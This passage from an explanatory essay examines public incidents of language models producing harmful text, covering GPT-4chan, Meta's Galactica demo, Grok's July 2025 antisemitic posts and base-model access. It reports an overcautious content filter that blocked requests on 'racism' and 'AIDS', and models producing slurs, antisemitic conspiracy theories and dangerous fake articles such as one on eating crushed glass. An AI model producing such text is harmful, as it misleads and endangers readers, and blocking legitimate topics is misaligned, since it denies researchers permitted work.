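Nobody seems to have published systematic toxicity scores for the posts. In the discussion *Decision to Post* on the model's page at Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, KCramer asked why Kilcher had let the model post unfiltered. Another commenter had tried the demo four times with harmless tweets and found three of the replies unacceptable. One was a single racial slur, and another turned a remark about climate change into an antisemitic conspiracy theory. The commenter guessed that about 20,000 of the 30,000 posts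 were toxic. But three out of four gives a 95% confidence interval of 19% to 99% for the true rate, and the bots were responding to posts on /pol/ rather than harmless tweets.

Hugging Face at first left the model available but turned off the tool for trying it in a browser. Its chief executive argued that the documentation clearly warned of the dangers and that researchers could learn from the model. After further objections, the company restricted access and then removed the model. By then people had downloaded it more than 1,400 times, and some had posted copies elsewhere.

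Kilcher challenged his critics to name a harm that GPT-4chan could cause and GPT-2 or GPT-J couldn't. He had a point, since both of those models can write abuse after a suitable prompt. But further training on /pol/ made GPT-4chan write it more often, so someone who wanted to flood a forum would have much less work to do finding prompts and selecting replies.

He also claimed that the model was more truthful than similar ones (Fortune, 2022). The claim is based on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. The Gradient points out that GPT-4chan, GPT-J and GPT-3 all did worse than random guessing on its multiple-choice questions. A model that reproduced fewer misconceptions and answered more at random would therefore score higher without having learned any more facts.

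### Galactica

Meta trained Galactica on 106 billion tokens, of which 83% came from scientific papers and only 1% from Common Crawl (Taylor, Kardas and colleagues, 2022, *Galactica*). About 0.3% consisted of tasks such as questions with answers, so Galactica wasn't strictly a base model, but Meta did no instruction tuning or preference tuning afterwards.

On 5,000 of Gehman and colleagues' prompts, Galactica was much less toxic than the other models tested, even when the prompts were toxic. This fits the view that training text largely determines toxicity, although the models also differed in other ways.

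Meta put a demo online in mid-November 2022. Within hours, users were sharing racist and false articles it had generated, Gizmodo reports. One claimed that Black people have no language of their own, and another described a fake study on the benefits of eating crushed glass. A writer for The Next Web asked for an article on the benefits of suicide and got one.

Snoswell and Burgess (2022), in *The Galactica AI model was trained on scientific knowledge*, called Galactica's output "alarmingly plausible nonsense". If a prompt asks for a paper on the benefits of eating glass, the model is likely to list benefits in the sober style of a journal. Such an article could injure a reader and still get a low toxicity score, as could polite advice to stop taking insulin.

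The demo's content filter rejected requests for text on "racism" and "AIDS", according to Computing's *Meta pulls Galactica language model three days after launch*. A scientist might well need to write about either subject. C4's word list had a similar fault, since it removed medical and legal pages along with offensive ones.

Meta took the demo down on November 17. The statement quoted in *Meta Halts Academic Paper Generator AI Demo After 3 Days* (2022) gave no reason and said researchers could still get the models. A year later, Joelle Pineau, Meta's vice president of AI research, told VentureBeat (2023) that the company had wanted to avoid misleading people into using Galactica for real work. She added that faults such as invented facts had surprised people at the time.

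ChatGPT, a tuned assistant that OpenAI released two weeks after Galactica, also invented facts but was a huge success. Pineau thought people had expected Galactica, a research project, to be a finished product. Public outcry is therefore a poor measure of how harmful a model's output is, because it partly reflects what people expected.

### Why the reports give no rate

Press reports on these releases can't be used to estimate how often a model produces harmful text, because they don't include a random sample of its outputs. Suppose 10,000 people each try ten prompts on a new model. They will see about 100 harmful outputs if one in 1,000 is harmful, and about 5,000 if one in 20 is. A journalist needs only three or four striking examples, so the coverage could be identical in both cases.

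People testing a new model also tend to look for its failures, as the writer for The Next Web did. A harmful output after a prompt on the benefits of suicide is weak evidence of what a student asking for a summary of a physics paper would get. But the press misses harmful text that users see in private and never share. Most AI Dungeon stories were private, and the public saw some of them only because of a leak.

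Press accounts can also disagree. *Meta Halts Academic Paper Generator AI Demo After 3 Days* says Galactica avoided the descent into racism common among public chatbots, whereas Gizmodo describes racist articles on the first day. Neither report is based on a sample that could show which account is right.

An operator with complete logs could do better, but it would still need a reliable way to classify the outputs. OpenAI built classifiers for hate speech, violence and other prohibited content, but still found it difficult to classify individual outputs reliably. It considered the outputs' effect on society even harder to measure at the scale of its API.

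### Grok, a tuned assistant

Public incidents don't always involve base models. In July 2025, Grok, a post-trained assistant that xAI runs on the social network X, posted antisemitic messages. xAI blamed changes to Grok's instructions. If that is right, the case resembles InstructGPT, which was more toxic than GPT-3 when told to be offensive.

xAI's explanation is the company's own account of its own failure. Even if it is correct, it only explains why the posts appeared when they did. Grok may have learned to write such text in pretraining, and tuning may have left that ability in place. The incident can't count as evidence of how often base models write toxic text, because nobody was using one.

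### Access to base models in 2026

Base models are still easy to obtain, including the versions of Llama, Mistral and Qwen that researchers tested in 2026. Anyone who downloads one can run it without the developer's filters or monitoring. OpenAI's safeguards for GPT-3 worked only because customers had to go through its API.

A restriction that limits downloads to researchers may not last. After the reaction to Galactica, Meta made researchers fill in a form to get the first Llama, a base model it released in February 2023. A week later, somebody posted a link to the model's parameters on 4chan.

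Developers usually publish a model card, a document describing a model's training and known faults. In its card for GPT-3, OpenAI discussed biases that would appear in the generated text. Kilcher was blunter in his card for GPT-4chan, writing that offensive output was very likely and strongly advising against real-world use without strict limits. By then, however, he had already let his bots post thousands of messages.

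*Yotsuba*, a newer model from frzr-labs, follows the same idea. It is a version of Qwen 2.5 further pretrained on more than 2 million threads from /pol/. Its card warns that the training data contains offensive material. Downloads are more tightly restricted, to researchers, institutions and safety teams that can prove they are legitimate, but the card also links to a website where people can try the model.
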